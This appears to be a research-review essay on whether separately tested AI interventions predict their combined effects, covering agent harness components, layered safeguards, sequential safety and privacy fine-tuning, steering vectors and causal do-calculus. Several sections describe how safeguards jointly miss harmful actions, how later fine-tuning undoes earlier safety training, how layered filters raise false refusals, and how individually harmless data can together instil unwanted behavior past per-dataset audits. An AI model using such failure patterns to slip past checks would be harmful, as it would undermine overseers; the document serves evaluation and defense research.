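The agents answered 100 questions from HotpotQA. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer.

A regression with one effect per component and no interactions accounted for about 92% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.916) on the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters. The paper concludes that practitioners can assess the value of each component independently. If that were true when each component is tested alone, most of the 32 conditions would have been unnecessary.

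But the regression used the scores of all 32 combinations, so each effect it estimates is an average over the settings of the other components. Even the paper's cross-validated figure of 0.872 comes from predicting each combination after fitting to the other 31. Tool use also explains most of the variation in the published scores. A model whose only input is whether tool use is on has an R² of 0.86, partly because agents without it also lacked the command for submitting an answer.

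The published table allows a fairer test. Take the score with no components and the five scores with one component each, add up the effects, and compare the forecasts with the 26 remaining combinations:

| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No components | 0.047 | 0.101 |
| Tool use alone | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| All five, forecast by adding | 0.330 | 0.333 |
| All five, measured | 0.210 | 0.372 |
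| Forecasts above the measured score | 25 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| Average size of error, adding | 0.082 | 0.045 |
| Average size of error, best single result | 0.071 | 0.035 |

For the 8B model, the forecasts have an R² of −0.23, so predicting the average score of 0.130 for every combination would have produced a smaller total squared error. The 0.916 figure comes from the same additive formula applied to the same agents and questions, but with the effects estimated from the whole table instead of six of its rows.

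Some of this is noise. The full table comes from a single random seed, and tool use alone did unusually well on that seed compared with its ten-seed average of 0.233. The single-seed result is used in 15 of the 26 forecasts. Replacing it with 0.233 lowers the forecast for all five components to 0.279, still well above their combined ten-seed average of 0.177.

The larger cause is that components that helped slightly on their own lowered the score when combined with tool use. Memory raised the 8B model's score by 0.028 on its own but lowered it by 0.104 when added to tool use. Structured reasoning raised the score by 0.052 on its own and lowered it by 0.067 when added to tool use, but it raised the score by 0.094 when added to an agent with planning, tool use and reflection. *More Is Not Always Better* found sign reversals like these in 18 of the 20 largest departures from diminishing returns.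 None of the 20 was statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple tests, so the general pattern is better supported than any particular reversal.

For the 70B model, the errors are mostly in the opposite direction. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70B model's by the same amount. The forecasts for the 70B model have a high R² of 0.89, but again nearly all of that comes from separating agents with tool use from agents without it. The forecasts help little in choosing among the 15 combinations that include tool use. The combination of tool use with planning, structured reasoning and reflection had the lowest forecast in that group, 0.315, but scored 0.434, the third-highest score in the table.

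In Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 0.396 and all five components together scored 0.398, so adding the other four barely changed the score. The three models are weak evidence that interference fades as models improve, because they differ in more than size and the 70B model ran in a compressed 4-bit version. ClawsBench also gives reason for caution, because its weaker model came closer to additivity and its stronger models had the large interactions.

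### Discounting the sum and ranking the parts

Adding the separate effects often overestimates the combined effect, so an evaluator might discount the sum, perhaps by about a third. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), when a prompt contained two cues about the user, the model's behavior shifted by about two thirds of the sum of the shifts each cue caused alone. The average shortfall was between 28% and 38% in all three models tested.

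The agent experiments were less consistent. In the Lean experiment, pairs of tools achieved 77% to 90% of the sum of their separate gains. The office agents achieved about 80% with Flash-Lite and about 50% with Pro and Sonnet. The 70B model with tool use and reflection achieved 138%. Discounting the sum by one third would have improved many of these forecasts, but the right discount for a new pair could be anywhere in a wide range, and for some pairs the sum should be raised instead.

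Separate evaluations can mislead even a developer who doesn't need an accurate score prediction and only wants to know which version of each part to ship. *Learning from Research* (2026) reports a case in which experimenters were assembling a harness from modules for tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. One candidate for the skills module completed 75.4% of the development tasks on its own, and another completed 73.7%. Replacing the first with the second raised the score of the full combination from 80.7% to 84.8%.

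The evidence for this reversal is limited. There were 57 tasks with three runs each, so the first gap is 3 runs out of 171 and the second is 7. It is safer to conclude that a small lead in separate tests is a weak reason to prefer one module to another. The experiment is also a counterexample to the best-single rule, because the best combinations beat their strongest single module by 3.5 points with one model and 4.7 with another.

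### When two safeguards miss the same cases

Multiplying failure rates has a natural use in safety, where a developer adds a second safeguard in case the first one misses something. Suppose one safeguard misses 10% of an agent's harmful actions and another misses 30%. If the misses are independent, both miss 3%. More generally, if the safeguards miss shares p1 and p2, the share that both miss is

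p1·p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

where ρ is the correlation between the misses. This follows from the definition of correlation. Record each safeguard's result as 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two records is the share of joint misses minus p1·p2, and dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(p1(1 − p1)) and √(p2(1 − p2)), gives ρ.

With miss rates of 10% and 30%, the square root is 0.137. The safeguards jointly miss 3% at ρ = 0 and 6% at ρ = 0.22, so a fairly weak correlation doubles the harm that gets through. The correlation cannot exceed 0.51 in this example, because the safeguards can't jointly miss more than the 10% that the better one misses. At that limit, the weaker safeguard catches nothing that the better one misses, so the best-single rule is exact.

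Even safeguards that work in completely different ways can tend to miss the same harmful actions, because some actions are harder for any safeguard to catch. Suppose two safeguards catch every blatant harmful action, but the first misses 20% of subtle ones and the second misses 60%, independently of each other. If half of the harmful actions are subtle, the overall miss rates are 10% and 30%. Both safeguards miss 12% of the subtle actions, which is 6% of all harmful actions, twice the 3% predicted by multiplying the overall miss rates. As with log-odds, the rule is correct for each kind of action separately but not for the two kinds combined.

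*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) provides some evidence that correlation can arise in this way. The experimenters gave eight language-model classifiers the same 20 prompts, running each prompt 100 times. The correlation between two classifiers was between −0.10 and 0.15 for repeated answers to the same prompt, but reached 0.69 when the experimenters pooled the answers to all the prompts. These are correlations between answers, and two accurate classifiers will agree across prompts because both are right. The 0.69 is therefore not an estimate of ρ, which concerns only the misses.

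An evaluator who has tested both safeguards separately on the same cases can calculate ρ by matching the results case by case, without running the safeguards together. This makes the identity more useful than a rule based only on the two averages. However, it requires that a case gets through the pair exactly when it would get through each safeguard alone. The invented complementary agent, with its confirmation rule and refund cap, doesn't meet this requirement. In 20 of its 100 conversations, each safeguard fails alone but the two together succeed, so the identity would predict 20 harmful conversations when there are none.

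A real stack can break the requirement in another way, because safeguards usually run in sequence and one may rewrite the text that the next one reads. Combined safeguards can also block harmless content more often than separate tests suggest. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) predicted a false-refusal rate of 0.60 for a set of layered safeguards from tests of each layer alone, but measured 0.83 for the whole set.

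### Adding changes in behavior

Success depends on many actions, so the effects of interventions may be closer to additive when measured on the actions themselves. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent Behavior Maps* using recorded runs of other agents. At each step of a recording, they showed a model the history so far, arranged as its own harness would arrange it, and calculated the log-probability that the model would take the recorded action next. The list of log-probabilities, after subtracting the model's average, is the agent's position on a map. Adding a component to the harness moves the agent to a new position.

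Fujikawa and colleagues scored 12 models with a basic harness and with each of four components added alone: retrieval of older steps, summaries of the history, repeated planning, and written reasoning before each action. They then added the shifts from two components to forecast each model's scores with both. On 359 recordings from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the forecast shifts were nearly the right length, and the median cosine between forecast and measured shifts was 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

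At a cosine of 0.90, a forecast misses by 44% of the length of the measured shift, even when the forecast's length is adjusted perfectly. Forecasts were better for retrieval combined with planning, with a median error of 25%. They were worst for planning combined with written reasoning, where the measured shift was only 74% as long as the forecast, another case of two components doing partly the same job. With six models on two other benchmarks, the median cosine fell to 0.81 for software tasks and 0.63 for household tasks in a text-based simulation.

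These results are still more regular than the success rates, and they suggest that some of the interactions in the agent experiments arise between the single action and the final score. Fujikawa and colleagues did not test whether the forecast positions predict the success rates of the combined harnesses. Their method also holds the history fixed. When an agent runs on its own, a small change in one action can change everything it sees afterwards, so two components whose effects add up on a recorded history may lead it into situations that no recording covers.

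## Do separate results predict combined changes to the model itself?

A developer can switch a prompt rule or a tool on and off without altering the model, but fine-tuning changes the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests and later fine-tunes it to forget private data. The second round starts from a model that the first has already altered, so it may not have the effect it had on the original model. Doing the two in the reverse order is a different intervention and can produce a different model. If order matters, ten changes have 9,864,101 possible combinations instead of 1,024.

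### Why the order matters

Adding the effects of separate changes can give the wrong prediction even for a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 4. Training on dataset A moves it halfway towards 0, and training on dataset B moves it halfway towards 8. A alone gives 2 and B alone gives 6. These are changes of −2 and +2, so adding them predicts 4. But training on A and then B gives 5, and training on B and then A gives 3.

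The same thing happens in a large model. Each training step changes the weights θ by −η·g, where g is the *gradient*, the direction in which the error on the training data rises fastest, and η is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step. After a step on A, the gradient for B is no longer g_B. It is approximately g_B − η·H_B·g_A, where the matrix H_B describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. One step on each dataset therefore gives approximately:

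- **A then B:** θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²·H_B·g_A
- **B then A:** θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²·H_A·g_B

Both results contain the sum of the separate changes plus an interaction that depends on the order. The two models differ by η²(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B). In the one-weight example, η is ½, the gradients are 4 and −4, and both H's are 1, so the difference is 2.

In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) used this formula to forecast which order of training on two datasets would leave a language model with the lower error on a third, without training it in either order. For instruction data, the forecast was right 98% of the time after one step on each dataset and 73% after 20, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test on a Llama model, the forecast's accuracy fell from 81.5% at 20 steps to 65.3% at 50. Many fine-tuning runs are much longer than 50 steps. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney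 (2026) also notes that with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, the effect of order is proportional to η instead of η², so it is larger when the steps are small.

Mixing the datasets can remove much of the effect of order. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems written in two incompatible but correct conventions. In nine arrangements that mixed or alternated the conventions, the model used one of them for 41% to 49% of its answers. The figure was 87% when all the data in one convention came before all the data in the other, as happens when a developer makes one change this month and another next month. These runs used a learning rate that shrank towards zero. With a constant rate, the mixed arrangements differed from each other about five times as much, while the result for separate blocks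 barely changed.

The order had little effect on how many problems Chen's model could solve. An evaluator who accepted answers in either convention would have seen almost none of the difference.

Changes to a model's *activations*, the internal values it computes while it runs, can interact even when their order doesn't matter. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a network multiplies two internal values that both equal x, so its output is x². Adding δ₁ to one value changes the output by δ₁x, and adding δ₂ to the other changes it by δ₂x. Making both additions changes the output by δ₁x + δ₂x + δ₁δ₂, which differs from the sum of the separate effects by δ₁δ₂. The attention layers of language models, which combine information from different parts of a text, multiply internal values in the same way.

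### Six defenses, two at a time

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested what happens when developers train one defense into a model and then another. They call their test ConflictEval. It covers six models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and two defenses against each of three risks:

- **Safety:** DPO trains the model to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, and CAT trains it to respond safely even when its input is distorted. The risk score is the share of 404 harmful prompts that get a harmful response.
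- **Privacy:** NPO makes the model less likely to produce the text it should forget, and RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of that text. The risk score measures how much of the text the model can still complete.
- **Fairness:** Unbias makes the model unlearn stereotypes. Task-vector editing (TV) first finds the weight change that makes a model more biased, then subtracts it. The risk score measures how far the model is from choosing equally between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

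Meng and colleagues paired defenses against different risks and tried both orders, which gave 24 sequences per model and 144 in all. To measure how much of the earlier defense's protection survived, they defined the *relative regression rate* (RRR) on the earlier defense's own risk:

RRR = (risk after both − risk after the earlier defense) / (original risk − risk after the earlier defense)

An RRR of 0 means the protection is intact, and 1 means it is completely gone. A negative value means the later defense reduced the risk further. A *defense conflict* is a sequence in which the later defense reduces the risk it targets but the RRR is positive.

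The scores for DPO and RMU on the smallest Llama model show how this works:

| | Safety risk | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither defense | 0.654 | 0.704 |
| DPO only | 0.467 | 0.701 |
| RMU only | 0.639 | 0.072 |
| DPO, then RMU | 0.525 | 0.066 |
| RMU, then DPO | 0.555 | 0.036 |

When RMU was applied after DPO, the safety risk rose from 0.467 to 0.525. The RRR is (0.5248 − 0.4670) / (0.6535 − 0.4670) = 0.31, so RMU undid 31% of DPO's reduction in safety risk. In the reverse order, the RRR is −0.058 because DPO slightly improved RMU's privacy protection.

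The RRR values for the two orders aren't comparable, because one measures safety and the other privacy, so they don't show that RMU should come first. RMU followed by DPO ends with a higher safety risk than the reverse order, because DPO achieved less than half its usual reduction on a model that had already been through RMU. ConflictEval records the weaker reduction as a smaller gain for the later defense, not as a conflict, so counting conflicts misses some harmful interactions.

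Adding the separate effects predicts a safety risk of 0.452 for this pair, which is too low for either order. For privacy it predicts 0.069, which is almost exactly right for DPO followed by RMU.

### How common and how predictable were the conflicts?

Meng and colleagues found conflicts in 57 of the 144 sequences: 30 of the 48 that began with a fairness defense, 18 of the 48 that began with a safety defense, and 9 of the 48 that began with a privacy defense. They counted conflicts of any size, and in 26 of the 57 the later defense undid less than a tenth of the earlier gain.

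In every model, CAT damaged an earlier fairness defense, undoing between 19% and 72% of its gain in each of the 12 sequences. CAT's learning rate was 200 times that of DPO, so the damage may come mostly from larger changes to the model rather than from safety training itself. Most other pairs behaved differently in different models. For example, NPO undid 70% of DPO's safety gain in the smaller Gemma model but reduced the safety risk further in the larger one.

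Meng and colleagues trained each sequence only once, and they caution that the counts describe only those runs, not how often the same defenses would conflict if someone repeated the training. A different random seed might turn some of the small conflicts into small improvements, but the consistent result for CAT is harder to explain by chance.

The published scores include each defense alone, so they can also be used to test the simple forecasting rules that worked unevenly for prompts and tools. In the 96 sequences that contain a safety defense, adding the separate effects mispredicts the safety risk by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for assuming that the other defense doesn't affect safety. Adding has a slightly smaller error for DPO (7 points against 9) but a much larger one for CAT (11 against 6). For CAT and TV on the larger Qwen model, adding predicts a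 negative risk.

Part of this error is unavoidable for any rule that ignores order. Reversing the order of the same two changes shifts safety risk by about 9 points on average, so a rule that gives both orders the same forecast must be wrong by at least 4.4 points on average.

Knowing the order doesn't lead to an easy correction either. The later change has more influence in the one-weight example, but putting the safety defense last gave the lower safety risk in only 18 of 48 comparisons and the higher risk in 29, with one tie. Many of these differences are small, but they offer no support for a general policy of putting safety last. For individual pairs, the order can matter a lot. When CAT and TV were combined on the larger Qwen model, 29% of the harmful prompts succeeded if TV came last and none did if CAT came last.

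### Do the defenses undo each other inside the model?

Meng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations. For each risk, they found a direction that separates, for example, harmful requests from harmless ones, and confirmed that pushing activations along it changed the model's behavior as expected. They then measured how far the earlier defense had moved the activations along that direction, and whether the later defense moved them further or back.

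They did this for 11 sequences. In all eight where the earlier protection weakened, the later defense pushed the activations back. In the other three, it moved them further in the same direction. This is good evidence that defenses can conflict by reversing each other's internal changes, but Meng and colleagues selected the 11 cases and don't claim that all conflicts work this way. The size of the reversal also didn't predict the size of the damage well. A small reversal accompanied the loss of 70% of the earlier gain in one case, while a reversal about 26 times as large accompanied a loss of 4.5% in another.

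The measurement can't serve as a forecast, because it requires the model's activations after both defenses have been applied. But it did suggest training the later defense with a penalty for reversing the earlier one's changes. When Meng and colleagues did this, the earlier protection no longer weakened in any of the six conflicts they tried, and the later defense kept about 97% or more of its benefit. The penalty in effect gave the later training information about the earlier defense, which it wouldn't have had if the two were developed separately.

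### Effects on outcomes that nobody targeted

Forecasting a combined safety score requires knowing how each change alone affects safety, even if the change has another purpose. In ConflictEval, NPO alone raised the smaller Gemma model's safety risk from 0.57 to 0.81, although NPO is meant to remove private text. A team that tested it only for privacy would have missed this increase.

Several of the same researchers had already found many such side effects in *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025), which compared 32 defended models with their undefended versions on risks that the defenses did not target. The researchers built 18 of the defended models, and other developers had released the remaining 14. After excluding comparisons with very low starting risks, they had 166 results. The non-target risk showed a statistically significant rise in 83 of these and a significant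 fall in 45, so 77% showed a side effect.

These tests show that a particular defended model differs from its original, but not that retraining the defense would produce the same side effect, because the five runs in each comparison varied only the randomness in the models' answers. To check whether any fine-tuning would have the same effect, Meng and colleagues took four cases where the defense had increased risk and fine-tuned the original models on school mathematics problems instead. The risk fell in two cases and rose in the other two, but by about a third as much as with the defense.

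The side effects that evaluators found also depended on how they tested for them. One safety defense left a Mistral model just as likely as before to answer direct requests for private information. But when the researchers used prompts designed to extract memorized email addresses, the leakage rate was 60% higher than in the original model. An evaluator who tested only direct requests would have forecast the combination's behavior as if this defense had no effect on privacy.

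### Editing, unlearning and compression

An earlier study, *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024), tested 417 combinations of changes that developers make for more varied reasons. The changes came from three families. *Knowledge editing* changes particular facts a model has learned, such as who holds an office. *Unlearning* removes a body of knowledge. *Compression* makes a model cheaper to run, either by setting some weights to zero (*pruning*) or by storing weights less precisely (*quantization*). Most of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

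Kolbeinsson and colleagues defined two measures for an outcome scored from 0 to 1. *Order-free error* is 1 minus the score in the better of the two orders, so it shows how well the combination can work. *Order sensitivity* is the difference between the scores in the two orders. Both measures can cover one compression level or several.

Compression usually made the other changes less successful, but the best order depended on the compression method. Editing worked better before GPTQ quantization but after AWQ quantization. When the researchers edited facts by fine-tuning and used 4-bit GPTQ, the order-free error was 0.21 and the order sensitivity was 0.36, so about 79% of the edits worked in the better order and 43% in the worse one. With AWQ, the same editing method had an order sensitivity of only 0.04. Predicting how well edits will work in a quantized model therefore requires knowing the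 quantization method and the order of the two steps.

The most extreme result came from combining editing with gradient ascent, a crude unlearning method that trains the model to do worse on the material it should forget. With one editing method, all the edits worked in one order and none worked in the other. Gradient ascent also damages a model's general abilities, so few developers would choose it. RMU, the unlearning method that also appears in ConflictEval, was far easier to combine with editing, and its order sensitivity for edit success was 0.01 or less with all three editing methods.

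These interactions may not show up on a general benchmark. For one combination of editing and pruning, the order in which they were applied changed the share of successful edits by 24 percentage points but made no measurable difference to the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The ConflictEval models also mostly kept their MMLU scores while losing protection.

Another way to combine changes is to fine-tune separate copies of a model and then merge their weights. Researchers disagree about how much developers can learn about the merged model by testing each copy. *Will it Merge?* (2026) treats the ability to merge well as a property of the individual fine-tuned model, closely related to what the base model already knew. If nothing else mattered, a developer could certify each copy separately. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) instead attributes success to properties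 of the pair. Its predictions correlate with the results at 0.45 to 0.70, which accounts for roughly 20% to 50% of the variation. Predictions this accurate can help a developer choose which pairs to try, but they can't replace testing the merged model.

### Steering vectors

Developers can also change a model's behavior while it runs by adding a *steering vector*, a fixed direction in its activations that corresponds to a trait such as formality or speaking German. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, tested 126 combinations of a language and a behavior on nine models. In some versions, a small trained component called a *gate* decided how strongly to apply each vector, depending on the model's current activations. The score combines success at the language, the behavior and answering the question,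 and it is low if any of these fails:

| How the two traits were combined | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed strength for each vector | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained with the first already active | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Prompt asking for both traits | 72.4 |

All the steering versions in this table used the same vectors, so the gain of almost 18 points from training the gates together came from letting each gate adjust to the other. A gate trained alone is trained on activations that no other vector has altered, but in the combination it receives activations that the other vector has already changed in earlier layers. After joint training, the two gates were more often strongly active at the same time and more often pushed in opposite directions along their vectors.

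The vectors for different traits were nearly perpendicular. The traits could still interfere, because later layers can combine changes made in perpendicular directions, as in the network that multiplies two values.

Side effects on general knowledge also grew faster than adding the separate effects would predict. In two Llama models, average accuracy on four knowledge and reasoning tests was 70.7% without steering and 62.3% with one fixed-strength vector. Doubling that loss would leave accuracy at about 54%, but it fell to 41.6% with two vectors. Jointly trained gates kept accuracy at 63.9%.

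### Skills that work alone

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives the clearest case of separate results failing to predict a combination. Each skill in the paper is a small *soft prompt*, a block of 20 trained vectors placed before the model's input, and the model's weights stay unchanged. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps the digits in each neighboring pair, which turns that result into 66747328. Other skills edit the name or the total in a short record.

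If the skills worked independently, two that each succeed 90% of the time would both succeed 81% of the time. In experiments with four models on digits and three on records, average accuracy with two skills in one call was at most 7.6%. When the model applied one skill, wrote down the answer and applied the other in a separate call, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

Distance from the input caused some of this failure, regardless of the partner skill. Shifting a skill 20 positions away from the input, with nothing in the gap, disabled 63 of 66 digit skills. The experimenters then trained skills to tolerate inserted material. On two of the four models, most of these skills kept working next to a random block of the same length and size but still failed next to another trained skill.

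A further test on those two models came close to isolating what separate evaluations fail to detect. The experimenters retrained skills alongside particular partners, and the pairs reached a median accuracy of 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on the other. They then replaced each partner with another block that had learned the same operation and scored at least 90% by itself. Accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5% respectively, even though both the original partners and their replacements had passed the separate test.

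These are small models on artificial tasks, and the experimenters designed the replacement test after seeing earlier results. The failure also isn't universal, since the digit skills combined well with operations that appeared in their training. The success of separate calls suggests that separate results can be more useful when the second skill receives an ordinary number, of the kind it was trained and tested on, than when it has to work on an internal state the other skill has changed, as it does in a single call.

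### Combining training data

Training on several datasets at once removes the question of order, but the datasets can still interact. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that problematic fine-tuning data with little or no effect by itself can give a model unwanted behavior once a developer adds harmless data. This is complementarity, but the combination creates a problem instead of preventing one, so an auditor who tested each dataset separately could approve both.

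Longer training alone does not explain the effect, because the behavior still did not appear when Clarke and colleagues trained a model on only the problematic data for as many steps as their largest mixture required. They conclude that it isn't always possible to judge part of a training set as harmless without knowing the rest. Their language-model experiments used two small open-weight models and data they constructed for the purpose, so it is unclear how often this happens by accident or when much larger models are trained.

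## When does knowing the causal structure make the combined effect computable?

Many of the interactions described so far arose because two changes reached the same part of a system, such as one prompt or one set of weights. When a developer knows that two changes act in different places, that knowledge can replace testing them together. The usual way to write down such knowledge is a *causal graph*, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it may affect directly. A two-headed arrow marks two variables that share an unmeasured cause.

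The useful information in a causal graph is in its missing arrows. If there is no arrow from a prompt rule to harm, the rule can affect harm only through other variables in the graph. If there is an arrow, the rule may affect harm directly, which rules nothing out. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues point out that even the graph X → Y means only that intervening on Y leaves X unchanged and that, once we know the value of X, how X came to have it makes no difference to Y. The graph doesn't imply that X causes Y.

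### The three rules of do-calculus

A forecast for a joint intervention starts as an expression like P(y | do(R = 1, T = 0)), which describes an experiment nobody has run. *Do-calculus*, published by the computer scientist Judea Pearl in 1995, has three rules for rewriting such expressions in terms of data that someone has. Informally, they are:

1. An analyst may ignore an observation if it carries no further information about the outcome, given everything else she has set or observed.
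2. She may treat setting a variable as equivalent to seeing it take that value if, given everything else, only the variable's own effect connects it to the outcome.
3. She may drop an intervention that has no remaining route to the outcome.

She checks these conditions on the graph after deleting the arrows into any variable that somebody sets, because setting a variable overrides its usual causes. An unmeasured confounder, such as an unlogged feature of the customer's request, prevents her from applying the second rule.

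The notation do(x) means fixing a variable at a value, but many prompt rules, such as "issue a refund only if the customer confirms", change how an agent chooses. An analyst can treat the presence of the rule as a variable, as the examples below do, or use the inference rules in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020), which cover interventions that depend on other variables or on chance.

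### When the harness fixes the tool call

Suppose the confirmation rule can change the refund agent's harm rate only by changing whether the agent calls the refund tool. The graph has an arrow from the rule R to the call T and another from T to harm Y, but none from R to Y. The customer's request, which nobody has logged, affects both T and Y.

The developer now changes the harness so that it blocks every refund call. This sets T to 0 and deletes the arrows into T, so R no longer has a route to Y. By the third rule,

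P(y | do(R = 1, T = 0)) = P(y | do(T = 0))

Testing the block alone therefore gives the combined result. Suppose the harm rate is 10% with neither change, 8% with the rule alone and 4% with the block alone. Adding the effects predicts 2% for both, but the graph implies 4%. The unlogged request doesn't matter, because the calculation never compares runs in which the agent chose to call the tool with runs in which it didn't.

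The result depends on the graph having no arrow from R to Y. A rule about confirming account changes could also make the agent more careful with changes that don't involve refunds, which could bring the combined rate below 4%.

Tests that neither force nor block the tool call can sometimes expose such an arrow. If the graph is right, the share of rule-on runs with both a call and harm can't exceed the harm rate under forced calls. Similarly, the share of rule-off runs with a call but no harm can't exceed the no-harm rate under forced calls. The two forced-call rates add up to 100%, so the graph is wrong if the two measured shares add up to more than that. A lower total doesn't confirm the graph, and a small direct effect would rarely push the total above 100%.

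### Two stages with a log between them

Now suppose the agent works in two stages. One model call finds the customer's account, and a second call decides what to do with it. The harness logs whether the first stage opened the right account. One team improves the lookup and another adds a confirmation rule to the second stage only. With invented numbers:

| | Wrong account opened | Harm if right account | Harm if wrong account | Overall harm |
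|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 20% | 5% | 50% | 14% |
| New lookup only | 5% | 5% | 50% | 7.25% |
| Rule only | 20% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Both, calculated | 5% | 2% | 10% | **2.4%** |

The last row takes the first stage from the lookup's test and the second stage from the rule's test. The overall rate is 95% × 2% + 5% × 10% = 2.4%. In general, if w is the logged result of the first stage,

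P(y | do(a1, a2)) = Σ_w P(w | do(a1)) × P(y | w, do(a2))

This formula doesn't assume that the interventions' effects on harm add or multiply. In the example, adding them predicts an impossible −3.15%, and the interaction is +5.55 points. The interaction is large because most of the harm the rule prevents occurs in wrong-account conversations, which the new lookup makes rarer.

The stages must not share a hidden cause. Suppose that, of the 20 wrong-account conversations per 100 under the old lookup, 15 had clear requests and 5 had ambiguous ones. With the rule on, the agent recovers in all the clear cases but does harm in 40% of the ambiguous ones, which gives the 10% in the table. If the new lookup fixes only the 15 clear cases, the remaining wrong-account conversations include 2 harmful ones per 100 instead of the predicted 0.5, and the true combined harm rate is 3.9%.

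The separate tests might not reveal this problem. They give exactly the numbers in the table if, without the rule, half of the wrong-account conversations end in harm whether the request is clear or ambiguous. An evaluator can partly check for the problem by confirming that the new lookup leaves the two conditional harm rates unchanged and that the rule leaves the wrong-account rate unchanged. If she has logged which requests are ambiguous, she can avoid the error by calculating separately for clear and ambiguous requests.

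Every result that the new first stage produces must also have occurred in the test of the second change. If the new lookup sometimes opens two accounts at once and the old one never did, the test of the rule didn't cover how the second stage handles two accounts.

*Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) shows that do-calculus can give wrong answers when this requirement is ignored. In its example, two settings always have the same value in the data. Each setting affects its own outcome, and the outcomes share a hidden cause. The standard method returns a formula for the result of giving the two settings different values, but the formula conditions on a combination of settings that never occurs. Two models that imply exactly the same data give different results for this intervention, with the outcomes matching with probability 4/9 in one and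 5/9 in the other. A combination can also be missing from a small dataset by chance.

### An algorithm for mixed experiments

The two-stage formula comes from Lee, Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *General Identifiability with Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*. Their example has one trial of a blood-pressure drug and another of a diabetes drug. They want the effect of both drugs on heart disease when the first drug acts through blood pressure. They solve the general problem with an algorithm that takes three inputs:

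- the effect the analyst wants, such as P(y | do(x1, x2));
- a causal graph, including the two-headed arrows for hidden causes;
- a list of the available experiments, each described by the variables that somebody set.

The algorithm returns either a formula that uses only results from the listed experiments or a report of failure. For the two drugs, it first splits the target into one term for blood pressure and one for heart disease, which is possible because those two variables share no hidden cause. The diabetes drug doesn't affect blood pressure, so the third rule removes it from the first term. The blood-pressure drug has no effect on heart disease once blood pressure is fixed, so the third rule removes it from the second term. The second rule then replaces setting blood pressure with observing it. Each term now corresponds to a trial that someone has run.

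Failure means that the target isn't identifiable. Two causal models fit the graph and every listed experiment but give different values for the target, so no derivation can produce a formula for it. In a simple case, an outcome has two causes, and each shares a different hidden cause with the outcome. Experiments on each cause alone don't determine the effect of setting both.

The analyst can then run another experiment, log a hidden cause, or add an assumption about the form of the effects, such as the additivity that Kekić and colleagues use. She can also default to the distribution closest to uniform among those that fit the constraints, as Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) do in *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data*. They describe such a distribution as a guess based on certain statistical properties of the data, not as an estimate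 of the true distribution.

The same algorithm covers the reverse problem of recovering separate effects from joint tests. Lee and colleagues imagine an internet company that tests several features at once and wants to reward each team for its own contribution. In one of their graphs, each feature affects only its own outcome, so the joint experiment gives each feature's separate effect. In two other graphs, at least one of those effects is impossible to recover.

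Kivva and colleagues found a gap in the original proof that the algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists. The proof relied on models where some combinations have zero probability, and the algorithm can return wrong formulas when such models are allowed. Kivva and colleagues gave a corrected algorithm, and the 2022 revision of the paper by Lee and colleagues requires every relevant combination to have a positive probability.

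This requirement is hard to meet in AI evaluations because the prompt rule is always off in a controlled test of a tool. The two-stage formula still works because it uses the second stage's behavior for each value of the log, not for each setting of the first intervention. If the rule also affects harm directly, predicting the combined effect requires the second stage's behavior with the rule on, which the separate controlled tests don't measure.

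### Estimating joint effects from two experiments

Jung, Diaz and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Causal Effects Identifiable from a Combination of Observations and Experiments*, write that the identification problem is solved in theory but the solution is hard to apply in practice, especially in estimation. An analyst has to estimate the probabilities in the formulas from limited samples, often with many recorded variables.

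Jung, Tian and Bareinboim (2023), in *Estimating Joint Treatment Effects by Combining Multiple Experiments*, provide conditions and estimators for a useful class of cases. Imagine that the company with the two-stage agent randomizes the lookup version in one experiment and records the request type C and the account result W. In a second experiment it randomizes the confirmation rule and also records harm. Some customers already have the new lookup during the second experiment, but the company didn't choose them at random. The joint effect is computable under two graphical conditions:

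- The rule doesn't affect C or W.
- When the company sets the rule, C and W block every path through common causes that links the lookup version to harm.

With x1 for the new lookup and x2 for the rule, the expected outcome is then

E[Y | do(x1, x2)] = E_x1[ E_x2[Y | C, W, x1] ]

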